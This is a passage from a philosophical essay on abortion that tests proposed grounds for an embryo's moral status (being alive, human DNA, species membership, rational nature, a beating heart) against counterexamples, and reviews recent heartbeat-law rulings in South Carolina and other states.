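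Jaworska and Tannenbaum include species, ecosystems and mountains among the things whose moral status people debate. Paul Taylor denies that any of these has moral status, because he thinks a mountain has no good of its own and the good of a species is only the good of its members. But even people who think a mountain matters for its own sake rarely think levelling an uninhabited one is about as bad as killing a person. At most, such examples show that a thing can have *some* moral status without being alive.

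A better counterexample would be a being that thinks, feels and cares about its future but has no biology. Believers traditionally describe angels this way, and a conscious machine would be another example, if one is possible. Destroying such a being against its will seems about as bad as killing a human adult. Paul Taylor's remark about the car wouldn't apply to it, because its needs would be its own. It would have no cells or metabolism, so if a defender of the principle insisted that it was alive, that could be true only in Rachels's biographical sense.

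## Having human DNA and belonging to the human species

People who give up the principle about life because of grass and bacteria often reply that Emm's life is different because it is *human*. The simplest version of this reply is about DNA:

1. Emm has human DNA.
2. It is always seriously wrong to kill something that has human DNA.
3. So it is seriously wrong to kill Emm.

### Human DNA

Emm has human DNA, but so does nearly every living cell in an adult's body. In *Arguments Against Abortion*, a chapter on Humanities LibreTexts, Nobis and Grob give counterexamples to the second premise. Scratching an itch or shaving can kill skin cells. A technician might wash a dish of human tissue down the drain, and a surgeon might cut out a tumour. Nobody thinks any of this is even slightly wrong, let alone about as bad as killing an adult.

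The tumour is a weaker example than the others because it threatens the patient's life, so a defender of the principle could call its removal self-defence. The culture of human cancer cells that Marquis mentions avoids this problem, since cells in a dish threaten nobody. The best-known such culture comes from Henrietta Lacks, whose tumour cells laboratories have grown since 1951. Many people think her doctors wronged her by taking the cells without asking, but nobody thinks a technician who throws out a dish of them has killed someone.

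Some opponents of abortion add that an embryo's DNA differs from its mother's, so Emm isn't simply part of Taylor's body. They are right about Emm, but the principle still fails. Mutations make a tumour's DNA different from the patient's too. People also don't need distinctive DNA to deserve protection, because identical twins share almost all of theirs and killing either twin is as bad as killing anyone else.

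The principle may appeal to people partly because of the phrase "human rights", which is often explained as rights we have simply because we are human. Nobis and Grob reject this explanation, pointing out that a human heart is human and has no rights. A defender of human rights could fairly answer that the phrase refers to human *beings*, not tissue, which suggests a better principle.

### Whole human organisms

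An organism is a living individual whose parts work together to keep the whole alive and, early in life, to make it grow and develop. A kidney is alive but is only part of an organism, and cells in a culture multiply without forming a body. Emm's heart, limbs and brain are developing together in a regular order, so she is a whole organism, though a very dependent one. The principle that it is always seriously wrong to kill a human organism therefore applies to Emm but not to skin cells, tumours or hearts.

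The conservative writer Ramesh Ponnuru relies on this difference. In his view, an adult and an embryo are both complete human organisms, unlike a kitten or a sperm cell, and the adult's greater age and abilities are only a difference of degree. The philosopher Neil Sinhababu, reviewing Ponnuru's book in The American Prospect, replies that killing the kitten would be worse than killing the embryo. Many readers will agree, but the example can't persuade Ponnuru, because he and Sinhababu already disagree about the status of embryos.

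A better test needs a human organism whose status doesn't depend on one's view of abortion. The usual choice is anencephalic babies, who lack the higher brain. The brain stem may keep their heart and lungs working for a while, but they have never been conscious and never will be. The organism principle implies that killing such a baby is about as bad as killing an adult. Nobis and Grob think doctors may let these babies die even when treatment could keep them alive, since being alive does them no good. But this is only indirect evidence against the principle, because doctors may also let some dying adults go without further treatment, and nobody infers that killing those adults against their will would be fine.

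McMahan rejects the principle's implication more directly. He argues, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status*, that if killing an anencephalic infant is seriously wrong, so is killing an animal that completely lacks the capacity for consciousness, a conclusion he finds unacceptable. His opponents will reply that the infant is human and the animal isn't, so the argument works only against someone who already doubts that this difference matters. McMahan also concedes that common sense has no firm view about these infants. Kumar (2008), in *Permissible Killing and the Irrelevance of Being Human*, concludes that we can learn little from them. That seems too dismissive, since many people are at least unsure whether killing such an infant would be as bad as killing an adult, although their uncertainty is a poor basis for refuting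 the principle.

Similar doubts apply to the case of patients who have permanently lost consciousness, which Warren used against the idea that being genetically human is enough for moral status. In *On 'Modal Personism'*, McMahan holds that each of us is essentially a being with the capacity for consciousness, which would explain why such a patient's body lacks the patient's status. On this theory, if McMahan irreversibly lost that capacity, a living human organism might remain, but it would not be him.

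The rival theory is that each of us *is* a human organism. McMahan thinks cerebrum transplants refute it. If surgeons could move your cerebrum, the part of the brain that supports your thoughts and memories, into another body, you would seem to go with it, while the organism you left behind might stay alive. He also cites conjoined twins with two heads and one body, who seem to be two people sharing a single organism. If he is right, killing a permanently unconscious body kills an organism but not one of us, and an early embryo like Emm isn't yet one of us. He admits that his own theory is controversial, so it can't settle the matter for someone who is more confident that the patient is still there than that any theory of identity is true.

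So the organism principle has no counterexample as clear as the dish of skin cells. The principle still needs an explanation, because a mouse is also a whole organism and killing one isn't seriously wrong. The morally relevant difference is supposed to be that Emm belongs to the human species.

### Intelligent beings that are not human

Belonging to the human species isn't necessary for protection. Warren's example of a space traveller shows this, because it would be wrong for him to eat the thinking strangers he meets. Fiction has many similar cases, and Sinhababu mentions Frodo, Spock and Yoda. Marquis opposes abortion, but he counts it as a merit of his theory that it would protect aliens with futures like ours.

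Most defenders of species membership therefore claim only that being human is sufficient for full moral status, and accept that having sophisticated mental abilities is also sufficient. Jaworska and Tannenbaum test this claim in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy by imagining "Martians", a species as intelligent as ours. Some Martians, like some humans, have severe cognitive impairments. Under this claim, a human with such impairments has full moral status, but a Martian with the same limited abilities does not. This seems arbitrary, since both belong to species whose other members can reason.

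The Martian seems to deserve the same protection as the impaired human, and for the same reason, which casts doubt on whether being human explains the impaired human's status. The case doesn't refute the claim that being human is sufficient for moral status, because the Martian isn't human.

Travis Timmerman raises a different difficulty, about what "human" means. Jaquet (2025) describes Timmerman's two cases in *Ours Is a Speciesist World, Really*. A baby called Anomaly has human parents and looks like any other baby, but a huge random mutation means that she could never have children with a human, and her mental abilities will never exceed a dog's. Irene is a cognitively disabled woman whose mental abilities are also similar to a dog's. A wicked scientist gives her a chemical that makes her look exactly like a dog but leaves her human DNA intact. Anomaly isn't human if being human depends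 on DNA, and Irene isn't if it depends on observable traits. Yet most of us would think that both matter as much as they would have without the mutation or the chemical.

Jaquet opposes favouring humans but doubts that these cases would change many minds. Most people would say that Anomaly and Irene are both obviously human, and that the definitions are at fault. This reply is reasonable, since we often use words correctly without being able to define them. But it makes species membership less like the plain biological fact it first appeared to be. If we call Anomaly human partly because we already think she deserves protection, her being human can't also explain why she deserves it.

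### The argument from marginal cases

The best-known argument against giving species any weight is at least as old as Porphyry, who defended vegetarianism in the third century. Its usual name, "the argument from marginal cases", is unfortunate, because it suggests that some people are only marginally human. One version runs as follows:

1. Some human beings have mental abilities no greater than those of some animals.
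2. Apart from their species, nothing else about these human beings gives them a higher moral status than those animals.
3. Belonging to the human species does not in itself give anyone a higher moral status.
4. Two beings have the same moral status unless some morally relevant difference explains why one has more.
5. So these human beings and these animals have the same moral status.

The first premise is open to doubt. Eva Kittay denies that we have reason to assume that any human being completely lacks capacities such as self-awareness. McMahan replies that because the brain develops gradually, its development has very probably stopped in some people before such capacities appeared. Even so, as *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* stresses, it is very hard to know this about any particular person, especially one who doesn't speak. People who spend a long time with someone who at first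 seemed unresponsive often report coming to recognise her wishes and moods. This uncertainty is a strong practical reason to treat every human being as having full moral status, but the reason rests on the risk of error and would lose its force if we had perfect tests.

Opponents can attack the second premise by pointing to the potential of infants, but that argument doesn't cover people whose impairments are permanent. They can also point to the love of these people's parents. That love gives everyone else a reason to respect the parents' feelings, but a disabled orphan would lack the same protection. The fourth premise is hard to deny, because a difference in status that nothing explained would be arbitrary. Most of the dispute is therefore about the third premise.

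The conclusion leaves open whether we should treat animals better or these human beings worse. McMahan thinks our beliefs about animals need to change more, but he accepts that our beliefs about some humans would have to change too. Researchers are allowed to do painful and sometimes lethal experiments on monkeys that they are never allowed to do on a human being who can't consent, however limited her abilities. Most people would find it abhorrent to give her even slightly less protection than anyone else, so for them the argument is a reason to look for the mistake in its third premise.

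### Kagan's challenge to the charge of speciesism

Richard Ryder coined the word "speciesism" to draw a parallel with racism, and Peter Singer made it famous in *Animal Liberation*. According to Singer, racists violate a principle of equal consideration, which requires us to give like interests equal weight whoever has them. Someone who discounts a pig's pain because the pig isn't human violates the same principle. If Singer is right, favouring one's own species is mere prejudice, and the third premise follows.

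Kagan (2016), in *What's wrong with speciesism?*, reports that he long found this charge compelling but came to doubt it. Jaquet (2022), in *What's Wrong with Speciesism*, presents Kagan's challenge as a dilemma, because the principle of equal consideration can mean two things. If it means that nothing about the being who has an interest can ever affect how much the interest counts, it seems to have counterexamples. For instance, many people think that a murderer's interest in staying out of prison counts for less than an innocent person's. If it means instead that like interests count equally unless their owners differ in some relevant way, a speciesist can accept it, because he thinks that species is a relevant difference. In that case, Singer's argument assumes what it was meant to prove.

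This leaves open whether species matters, but it means that critics can't rely on the comparison with racism alone and have to explain why species is irrelevant.

Kagan also doubts that most of us are speciesists. When Superman is dying from Kryptonite, hardly anyone thinks that his pain matters less because he isn't human. Kagan suggests that we care about persons, meaning beings who are rational and self-aware, and about beings who *could have been* persons. He calls this view "modal personism", since "modal" is the philosophical term for matters of possibility and necessity. A woman with a severe impairment from an injury before birth isn't a person in this sense, but she could have been one if she had developed normally. On Kagan's view, her interests count for more than a pig's because a pig could not have been a person.

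Jaquet objects with the case of Grace and Jane, two women with identical, very severe disabilities. Grace's disabilities come from an accident of fetal development and Jane's from her genes. Grace could have been a person but Jane, it seems, couldn't, so modal personism gives Jane a far lower moral status. Kagan reports that he finds this intuitive, but nobody Jaquet has asked does. Jaquet also questions whether the Superman case shows that we aren't speciesists, because a racist who despises only one race is still a racist, and in one survey many people preferred to save a human over an equally intelligent alien.

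McMahan objects that Kagan's official definition covers beings who have lost the chance to become persons but leaves out those who still have it, such as healthy newborns. That would rank an anencephalic infant, who on Kagan's assumptions could have been a person, above a healthy one, which is impossible to believe. Kagan could extend the definition to beings who may yet become persons. But then if scientists found a gene sequence that slowly made a dog's brain capable of reasoning, ordinary dogs might qualify, and the view would no longer single out humans. David DeGrazia asks the more basic question of why narrowly missing out on personhood should give anyone a higher status. Missing out is a misfortune, and misfortune usually calls for help or compensation, neither of which is the same as status.

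Kagan isn't confident that his view can survive such objections. In *Why Speciesism is Wrong*, Singer (2016) adds that a closely related view is already found in natural law ethics, the tradition going back to Thomas Aquinas that bases morality on human nature. On this related view, a being's interests count for more if the typical adults of its species are persons.

### Rational nature

Patrick Lee, Robert George and Francis Beckwith use ideas from this tradition to explain why every human organism matters. Lee (2017), in *Having a Rational Nature as the Basis for Being a Subject of Rights*, describes a rational nature as one oriented to conceptual thought and deliberate choice. On this view, a human being has a rational nature for as long as she exists, but she gains the *ability* to reason as a child and may lose it in old age. A sleeping adult, a newborn and Emm therefore all have a rational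 nature, though none of them can use it at the moment.

The best argument for the view appeals to equality. Adults differ greatly in intelligence and self-control. If our status came from such abilities, it would be hard to see why people with more ability wouldn't have higher status. Omelianchuk, in *The Inviolateness of Life and Equal Protection*, therefore argues that equality must rest on a dignity that each of us has because of our rational nature, since a nature doesn't come in degrees. Ponnuru adds that any minimum level of ability we set to save equality will be arbitrary.

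Sinhababu answers that we set such minimums all the time. Maturity and political understanding come in degrees, but everyone above a certain age has an equal right to vote. John Rawls used the example of a circle, in which some points are nearer the centre than others but all are equally inside. So an ability can come in degrees while the status based on it doesn't. Still, we choose the voting age partly for convenience, and few people would be happy to set the threshold for the right to life that way. The argument from equality is a real difficulty for theories based on ability, but it isn't yet a reason to think that an unused nature confers the status.

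Nobis and Grob ask why it would. They say that we have rights because we are rational, and that the defence somehow makes these rights "trickle down" to embryos who have never reasoned about anything. Other moral characteristics don't work this way. Adults are responsible for what they do because they are rational, but Emm isn't responsible for anything, even if she has the same nature. A defender could reply that the right to life, unlike responsibility, depends on what a being is rather than on what it can do. That may be true, but without an argument for it, the defence comes close to restating the principle that it is always seriously wrong to kill a human organism.

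Infants with anencephaly and permanently unconscious patients are further possible counterexamples. A defender can reply that they have a rational nature that damage prevents them from expressing, or that the most severely damaged bodies are no longer human beings. Lee argues that neither brain-dead bodies nor people with radical cognitive impairments refute his view. Jaworska and Tannenbaum, however, see a dilemma for any view based on belonging to a rational *kind*. If the kind excludes those who can never reason, it leaves out some of the people the view was meant to protect. If it includes them because, for example, they have the right genes, then belonging to it doesn't require anything that obviously matters morally.

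### McMahan's Superchimps

Another defence bases moral status on what is normal for a species. Human beings normally learn to reason, so on this view every human being has full moral status, including those who never learn to. The view avoids arbitrarily favouring humans as such, because it treats impaired Martians and impaired humans alike, and it still denies full moral status to most animals.

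McMahan tests this idea by imagining a "Superchimp", a chimpanzee who gains the mental and emotional capacities of a ten-year-old child through gene therapy. If what is normal for chimpanzees decides how we may treat her, we may treat her like any other chimpanzee, and it is hard to imagine how we could justify this to her. A defender of the idea can avoid this result fairly easily by accepting that her own abilities are enough to give her full moral status.

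In the reverse case, which is harder, Superchimps multiply until they outnumber ordinary chimpanzees. Reasoning would then be normal for the species, so the ordinary chimpanzees would acquire full moral status, although nothing about them had changed. If a disease then killed most of the Superchimps, the ordinary chimpanzees would lose that status. But a being's moral status surely can't depend on how many other members of its species can reason.

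Kumar agrees that it can't, but he denies that "normal" has to mean "usual". Many of the seeds he sows in his vegetable garden never germinate, but it is still in their nature to grow into plants, and a seed that does so is not abnormal. In this sense, what is normal for a species is the life cycle of that kind of living thing, however many members complete it. Superchimps live so differently from chimpanzees that they may well be a new species, in which case their numbers would have no bearing on how we should treat chimpanzees.

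Kumar's answer deals with the objection about the number of Superchimps, but not with a variant from Jaworska and Tannenbaum. In this variant, the Superchimps are a separate species, as he suggests, and one is born with an impairment that leaves her with exactly the abilities of an ordinary chimpanzee. She would have full moral status and the ordinary chimpanzee wouldn't, though they differ only in their classification.

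Kumar could reply that they differ in another way, because something has gone wrong in the Superchimp's life but not in the chimpanzee's. This is plausible and helps to explain some common judgements. If a therapy could repair a defect in a human fetus's brain, most people would see a reason to use it for the fetus's own sake. They wouldn't see the same reason to give a dog new mental powers. McMahan's theory implies that the two reasons are equally strong, which he admits is deeply counterintuitive. Hershenov (2016) imagines a scarce serum that could either heal brain-damaged adults or turn healthy kittens into persons. He thinks intuition clearly favours healing the adults.

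These examples are good evidence that what is normal for a species affects what counts as a misfortune, and perhaps whom we should help. They don't show that it affects how bad killing is, because we might have more reason to cure the impaired Superchimp than to enhance the chimpanzee even if killing either would be equally bad.

Kumar therefore also argues that we justify the rules on how human beings should treat one another by appealing to values such as living a self-governed life, but that the rules then cover everyone born of human parents, including people who can't live such a life. Rule consequentialists similarly justify a rule by its good effects in general, then follow it even where breaking it would do more good. Kumar presents his argument as tentative, and it faces a familiar objection to rule consequentialism, which is that it is unclear why we should follow a rule in a case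 where the reason for it doesn't apply. He doesn't claim that human beings rank above other animals. He thinks that each species deserves a kind of respect that fits its own way of life, and that taking this seriously would require us to treat animals much better.

### The genetic basis for moral agency

S. Matthew Liao tries to protect nearly every human being without giving species any weight. In *The Basis of Human Moral Status* (2010), he proposes that a being has rights if it has the genetic basis for moral agency, the capacity to act for moral reasons. As Grau (2010) explains in *Moral Status, Speciesism, and Liao's Genetic Account*, the relevant genes must be active and working together in the organism, so skin cells in a dish don't raise the same problem as before. On Liao's view, the being needn't be a moral agent or have the potential to become one. A Martian, or even a machine,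 would qualify if something in it served the same function as the genes.

The theory covers Emm, since almost all embryos have these genes. It also covers many people with severe impairments, because Liao distinguishes damage to the genes for moral agency from damage that prevents those genes from having their usual effect. In some inherited disorders, for example, a faulty gene lets amino acids build up until they poison the brain. A special diet from birth can prevent this, so the basis for normal development must have been present.

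Grau attacks this distinction with a story about a child called Betsy, whose genetic disorder means that she will never be a moral agent. The doctors tell her parents that her genes for moral agency are intact, so on Liao's theory she has rights. Months later they call to say that they mixed up her results with those of another, equally disabled child, and that Betsy is missing one of the crucial genes. It is absurd to think that her parents could learn from this call that she has no rights after all. Liao offers only a sufficient condition, so he could say that Betsy has rights on some other ground, but he would then have to say what that ground is, and if it covered everyone, the genes would no longer be needed.

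The theory also seems to protect too much. Liao accepts that a cabbage with these genes properly integrated might have rights, though he suggests it might no longer be a cabbage. Grau imagines that damage leaves such a cabbage permanently unable to feel or think. It would still have rights on Liao's theory, and Liao thinks we should save a being with rights before a turtle, so his view apparently implies that we should save the cabbage first.

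A simpler objection underlies both cases. Liao allows that a machine's software could do the job of the genes, which suggests that the genes matter because of what they normally produce. If they can't produce it, it is hard to see what value they still have. In *The Genetic Account of Moral Status*, Liao (2012) replies that Grau's objections don't undermine the theory. The objection about value applies equally to a rational nature that its possessor can't express, so it is a problem for more than one attempt to protect every human organism.

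### Species as a relationship

Grau advises us to accept that simply being human matters. One way to explain this is to compare the human species to a family. Parents have special reasons to protect their own children that don't depend on how clever the children are. T. M. Scanlon argues that our tie to everyone "of human born" likewise gives us a strong reason to accord them the same status as other humans, and that acting on it isn't prejudice. Robert Nozick suggested that members of a species may owe special concern to one another.

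This explanation doesn't require every human being to have a valuable feature, so the anencephalic infant and the cancer-cell culture aren't counterexamples to it, as they are to claims about genes. But moral status is supposed to give *everyone* reasons. If a human baby's protection comes from her relationship to other humans, an intelligent Martian would have no such reason not to kill her. Nor would we have such a reason not to kill the infant of an intelligent alien species. Jaworska and Tannenbaum conclude that such accounts describe the special obligations of particular people but don't explain moral status.

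A defender might accept this and say that, as long as no Martians arrive, an obligation that binds every human being is enough protection. McMahan doubts that such an obligation exists. People identify with their family or nation, but hardly anyone takes pride in being human rather than a rabbit. A defender could reply that humans share ways of moving, feeling and communicating, which create fellowship even across great differences in ability, and that meeting another intelligent species might make us more aware of this fellowship. But *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* notes that this may only explain why we favour one another, not justify it. Many people also feel more fellowship with their own race, and that doesn't justify racial partiality.

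Bernard Williams thought this comparison with racism was mistaken. In "The Human Prejudice", he argued that critics of speciesism imagine themselves ranking the world's creatures from the point of view of the universe, but that there is no such point of view. Human beings can judge only by their own concerns, and even rationality and self-awareness seem valuable to us because of their part in human life. Nearly everyone also accepts "he's a human being" as a reason to help someone, whereas few people would openly offer "he's white". We often appeal to our common humanity when we condemn racism.

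Williams may be right that we can't leave our human perspective behind, but that perspective can include concern for creatures that aren't human, just as a person can judge by her own values and still value other people's happiness. Someone who objects to factory farming because pigs suffer doesn't need to judge from outside the human perspective, because she can appeal to something that most human beings already care about.

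It is also unclear what Williams's view implies about Emm. Some philosophers who share his approach, including Cora Diamond, hold that "human being" is more than a biological term. We learn what a human being is partly by learning how to treat one. For instance, we give human beings names and don't eat them when they die. In this sense, a newborn is plainly a human being, however limited her abilities. Whether a six-week-old embryo is one depends on how we already think it right to treat embryos, and philosophers who accept this account disagree about that.

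## Having a beating heart

Philosophers disagree about what makes something a human being, but anyone can recognise a heartbeat on a screen. That may be why "abortion stops a beating heart" has lasted so well as a slogan. The argument behind it follows the usual pattern:

1. Emm has a beating heart.
2. It is always seriously wrong to kill something that has a beating heart.
3. So it is seriously wrong to kill Emm.

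The earlier counterexamples don't work against the second premise, since grass, skin cells and tumours don't have hearts. Korman replies that a worm has a heart, and that killing a worm isn't seriously wrong.

### Worms, insects and oysters

The worm is a slightly awkward counterexample. Roundworms have no heart. An earthworm has several pairs of muscular vessels near its head that pump blood from a long vessel above the gut into another below it. Biologists often call the muscular vessels hearts, but some prefer "pseudohearts", and a defender of the principle could say that they don't count.

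Insects are a stronger counterexample. A mosquito's heart is a tube along its back that contracts in a regular rhythm. Someone who objects that a tube isn't a heart would have trouble defending the first premise, because the human heart also starts out as a tube. A trout's heart has separate chambers and valves, so it is even harder to deny that it is a heart. Some people think anglers shouldn't kill trout, but hardly any of them think it is about as bad as killing a person.

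Oysters may be the best counterexample. An oyster has a three-chambered heart but no brain, and diners often swallow it alive. Even people who worry about the feelings of fish and insects can usually accept that oysters lack moral status.

Nobis makes the same reply using animals in general, pointing out that most people, including opponents of abortion, don't think it is usually wrong to kill them. Relying on mammals would be risky, though. Regan argued that mammals past infancy matter as much as we do, and many people would be horrified if someone killed a healthy dog. Their horror has to do with what dogs feel and want, since nobody campaigns for dogs because they have hearts. Using a mammal as the counterexample would therefore raise a separate dispute, and it would be no better than an oyster for testing whether having a heart matters.

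### Cardiac activity at six weeks

Emm's biology has been easy to agree on so far, but here even the first premise has critics. About three weeks after conception, or five weeks by the doctors' count, muscle cells in a simple tube begin to contract. At around six weeks by the same count, a vaginal ultrasound can usually detect the movement. The embryo's heart can't be heard through a stethoscope, but the scanner sends out sound waves and can turn their changing echoes into the thumping noise that patients hear in the clinic.

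Michigan Public (2026) reports that the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists considers it "clinically inaccurate" to call this sound a heartbeat. The familiar sound of a heart comes from its valves, and at this stage the embryo has no valves, only heart cells with detectable electrical activity. But in *Planned Parenthood South Atlantic v. State of South Carolina* (2025), a South Carolina Supreme Court case about the state's heartbeat law, even the abortion provider Planned Parenthood granted that some physicians and scientists call the early activity a heartbeat.

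Emm is about two weeks past that stage. Her heart is dividing into chambers, and Planned Parenthood told the court that all four have formed only after about nine weeks. Whether she has a heart therefore depends on how complete a heart must be, but the moral argument fails either way. If rhythmic contraction is enough, both Emm and a mosquito have hearts. If a heart needs four finished chambers, chickens have hearts, but Emm, mosquitoes, oysters and trout do not.

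### Brain death, donor hearts and heart tissue

Restricting the principle to human hearts avoids the counterexample of the chickens. But a human heart can beat even when there seems to be nobody to protect.

The heart sets its own rhythm and keeps beating without signals from the brain as long as it gets oxygen. Before ventilators, this rarely mattered, because a person whose brain failed stopped breathing and the heart soon stopped too. A ventilator supplies oxygen, so the heart can now keep beating after brain death. Doctors diagnose brain death when the whole brain, including the brain stem, has irreversibly stopped working, and American law counts this as death. Surgeons who transplant a heart from a brain-dead donor first stop it with a cold solution. If a beating heart is enough for full moral status, these surgeons do something about as bad as killing a healthy adult, and few people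 who carry donor cards believe that.

If the law is right that the donor is dead, removing his heart can't kill him, so a principle about killing doesn't apply, and the case shows only that a dead body can have a beating heart. If Sinnott-Armstrong and Miller are right that he is biologically alive, removing his heart does kill him and the case is a genuine counterexample, but only for people who approve of the surgery, and not everyone does. In 2013, doctors in California declared thirteen-year-old Jahi McMath brain-dead. Her family rejected the diagnosis and moved her to New Jersey, where the law makes an exception for religious objections, and her body survived on a ventilator until 2018. Anyone who thinks she deserved full protection all that time will also disapprove of removing the donor's heart.

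A donor's dependence on a ventilator can't be what makes the surgery acceptable, though a defender might add that a heart isn't really beating on its own if it would stop without one. People paralysed by polio have lived for decades with machines that breathed for them, and killing one of them would plainly be murder.

Hearts can also beat outside any body. Some transplant teams use a machine that keeps a donor heart warm, supplied with blood and beating for hours on its way to the recipient. If the operation is cancelled and the heart can't be used, that is a great pity, but nobody has killed anyone. Biologists also grow heart muscle from human stem cells, and it twitches in the dish until someone discards it. A heart doesn't itself have a heart, so these cases don't strictly fall under the principle. They still suggest that a heartbeat isn't worth protecting for its own sake, and that if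 it matters, it must matter because of whose it is.

### People without a heartbeat

Someone might instead argue that killing is seriously wrong only if the victim has a beating heart, and conclude that an abortion in week four can't be seriously wrong because the heart hasn't started beating. Modern medicine provides several counterexamples to this principle.

In many heart operations, surgeons stop the patient's heart while a heart-lung machine circulates the blood, sometimes for hours. A nurse who switched off the machine to kill the patient would be a murderer. That patient is unconscious, which complicates the example, but people with artificial hearts can be awake. Gesund.at's *Drei Monate mit Titanherz überlebt* (2025) reports that an Australian man lived for 100 days with a titanium heart until he received a donor heart. The article describes the device as beating, but it doesn't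 contract. A disc suspended by magnets spins to push the blood round, and engineers can imitate a pulse by varying its speed. It would be absurd if the wrongness of killing him depended on whether the disc's speed varied.

In an earlier case, in 2011, surgeons in Houston replaced Craig Lewis's failing heart with two pumps that moved his blood in a steady stream, so he had no pulse. He could talk and sit up, and he lived for more than a month. Thousands of other people have a pump that assists a weak heart instead of replacing it. Many of them have no pulse that a nurse can feel, but they are a less clear example because their hearts usually still beat.

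Requiring circulation instead of a heartbeat would include all these patients but still exclude some others. To repair the aorta, surgeons sometimes cool a patient to around 20°C and stop the heart-lung machine as well as her heart, so her blood doesn't move for perhaps half an hour. Deliberately leaving the machine off would still be about as bad as any other murder.

These patients make it harder to believe that the heartbeat explains why killing is wrong. The man with the titanium heart had full moral status without a heartbeat, and whatever gave him that status presumably gives it to the rest of us too. The patients don't refute the argument about Emm, though, because it requires only that a heartbeat be sufficient.

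### The heartbeat as a sign

A paramedic feels for a pulse because it is a sign that the patient is alive. If she knows that the patient has a heart pump, she ignores the missing pulse and checks his breathing and skin colour instead. People disregard a sign when they know it is misleading. A ground of moral status, however, is the thing that matters, not evidence of something else. Someone who uses the slogan about beating hearts could fairly say that she only meant the heartbeat as a sign, but then she has to say what it is a sign of.

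A beating heart could be a sign of life. But Emm was alive for about three weeks before her heart started beating, and being alive isn't enough to make killing seriously wrong.

Lawmakers have usually chosen something more specific. In 2023 the South Carolina legislature called the fetal heartbeat "a key medical predictor" of live birth. The South Carolina Supreme Court cites good evidence for this from a 2004 study of women who were between six weeks and just over eight weeks pregnant and had no history of repeated miscarriage. Among those whose embryo had a heartbeat, 98% had a live birth.

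Good odds of survival can't be the ground either. Guillermo had swallowed poison and was certain to die within hours, but it was still seriously wrong for Nadja to kill him. And if a blood test in week four could predict live birth as accurately as a heartbeat does, nobody who cared about the prediction would have reason to wait for the heartbeat. The legal scholar John Noonan, who opposed abortion, also appealed to probabilities, but he thought the decisive jump came at conception, when a sperm's tiny chance of becoming a reasoning being is replaced by an embryo's good chance. In both versions, the odds seem to matter because of the life the embryo will probably have. Marquis defends that idea directly, without appealing to heartbeats.

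Another defence of the heartbeat is that, if life ends when the heart stops for good, it is only consistent to say that life begins when the heart starts. For centuries, people took someone to be dead when the heart and breathing had permanently stopped, and doctors still diagnose most deaths this way. But under the model law that most American states have adopted in some form, a person is dead if either circulation and breathing or all the functions of the brain have irreversibly stopped. If the beginning of life has to mirror the end, brain function is at least as good a marker as a heartbeat, and the brain takes much longer to develop than the heart.

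The word "irreversibly" causes a further problem. A heart that has stopped for good marks death because the body can't recover. A two-week-old embryo has no heartbeat either, but it is growing and its heart will normally start within days, so in that respect it is more like a patient in the middle of heart surgery than a corpse. Even if the first heartbeat marked the start of life just as the last marks its end, we would know only when a life begins. That wouldn't be enough to establish moral status, since a trout's life also begins at some point.

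### A beating heart in a human organism

The most promising revision combines the heartbeat criterion with the claim about human organisms, so that it is always seriously wrong to kill a human organism that has a beating heart. Oysters, chickens, donor hearts and twitching tissue are then no longer counterexamples. Brain-dead bodies may still be counterexamples, if they are organisms.

It is hard to say what a heartbeat adds to an embryo's moral status. If being a human organism is enough for full moral status, as Ponnuru believes, an embryo already has that status the day before its heart starts, and the heartbeat changes nothing. If it isn't enough, someone has to explain why adding the contractions of a tiny tube would make it enough. A heartbeat doesn't seem to affect moral status in adults, since Craig Lewis mattered just as much after his operation as before it.

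A defender could answer that the heart makes the embryo a single organism, because it is the first organ to start work and carries oxygen and nutrients to the rest. But the embryo's cells were coordinating well before the heart started beating. By the third week they had formed a head end and a tail end, and they had built the heart itself, so it is hard to believe that no organism existed until the first contraction. Even if none did, the heart would matter only because it produced a human organism, and the argument would depend entirely on whether killing any human organism is seriously wrong.

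### Heartbeat laws

South Carolina's 2023 Act bans most abortions once a doctor has detected a fetal heartbeat, which it defines as "cardiac activity, or the steady and repetitive rhythmic contraction of the fetal heart", inside the gestational sac (the fluid-filled structure around the embryo). Planned Parenthood argued that there is no fetal heart until the four chambers have formed, at about nine weeks. The state said that the ban starts at about six weeks. Emm was at eight weeks by the doctors' count, so whether Taylor could have had a legal abortion in South Carolina might have depended on who was right.

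In May 2025 the state's Supreme Court ruled in the state's favor. The judges found the definition ambiguous because doctors disagree about the precise meaning of every term in it, so they looked at what the legislature had intended. They counted at least sixty times in the 2023 session that a member had called the bill a six-week ban, and none that anyone had mentioned nine weeks. Planned Parenthood had also used the phrase "Six-Week Ban", more than 300 times by the state's count. The judges also reasoned that the medical evidence about live birth concerned the early cardiac activity. They concluded that the ban applies from the first steady contractions that an ultrasound can detect, whatever stage the heart has reached. Justice Hill agreed with the result but warned against inferring what legislators meant from what they didn't say.

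The ruling settles what a word means in a statute, not whether a heartbeat makes killing wrong. The legislature doesn't seem to have thought it does. In the Act's findings, it claimed a compelling interest in protecting unborn life from the outset of pregnancy, weeks before any heart beats. Three senators described the heartbeat line as a balance between that interest and the interest of the woman, who by then would have had "ample time" to decide. They thought she could have known about the pregnancy for a little more than a month. That estimate is high, because a woman with a regular cycle first misses a period at about week four, which leaves her roughly two weeks before the limit.

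A law also needs a line that doctors can check, and they can detect a heartbeat with an ultrasound scan. Someone could therefore support a heartbeat law as a workable compromise while accepting that oysters are a counterexample to the moral principle.

A newer law uses similar wording. The Wyoming Legislature's *Enrolled Act No. 29, House of Representatives* (2026) describes the heartbeat as a key indicator that an unborn child "is alive and will reach live birth". It dates the state's interest from "at least" that point, so the interest could begin earlier. Bloomberg Law's *Wyoming’s Six-Week Abortion Ban Blocked by State Trial Judge* (2026) reports that in April a judge stopped the state from enforcing the ban until a trial on whether it is constitutional.

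By late November 2026, thirteen states banned abortion at every stage of pregnancy, with some exceptions, and four more banned it after about six weeks (Rahman, 2026, *The States Where Abortion Laws Could Change After the Midterms*). Courts were still ruling on older heartbeat laws. In October, an Ohio court ruled on one that the state hadn't enforced since 2023 (Ingles, 2026, *Ohio court strikes down some specifics in unconstitutional six-week abortion ban*). Texas now bans nearly all abortions, but its 2021 heartbeat law remains on the books. The state's Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to that law in November, after advocacy groups argued that newer restrictions, among other things, had made the case moot (Runnels, 2026, *Texas Supreme Court dismisses lawsuit over 2021 abortion law*). Georgia's governor-elect, Keisha Lance Bottoms, campaigned on repealing that state's six-week ban,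 but Republicans kept a two-seat majority in the state Senate.

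## Being attached to another person's body

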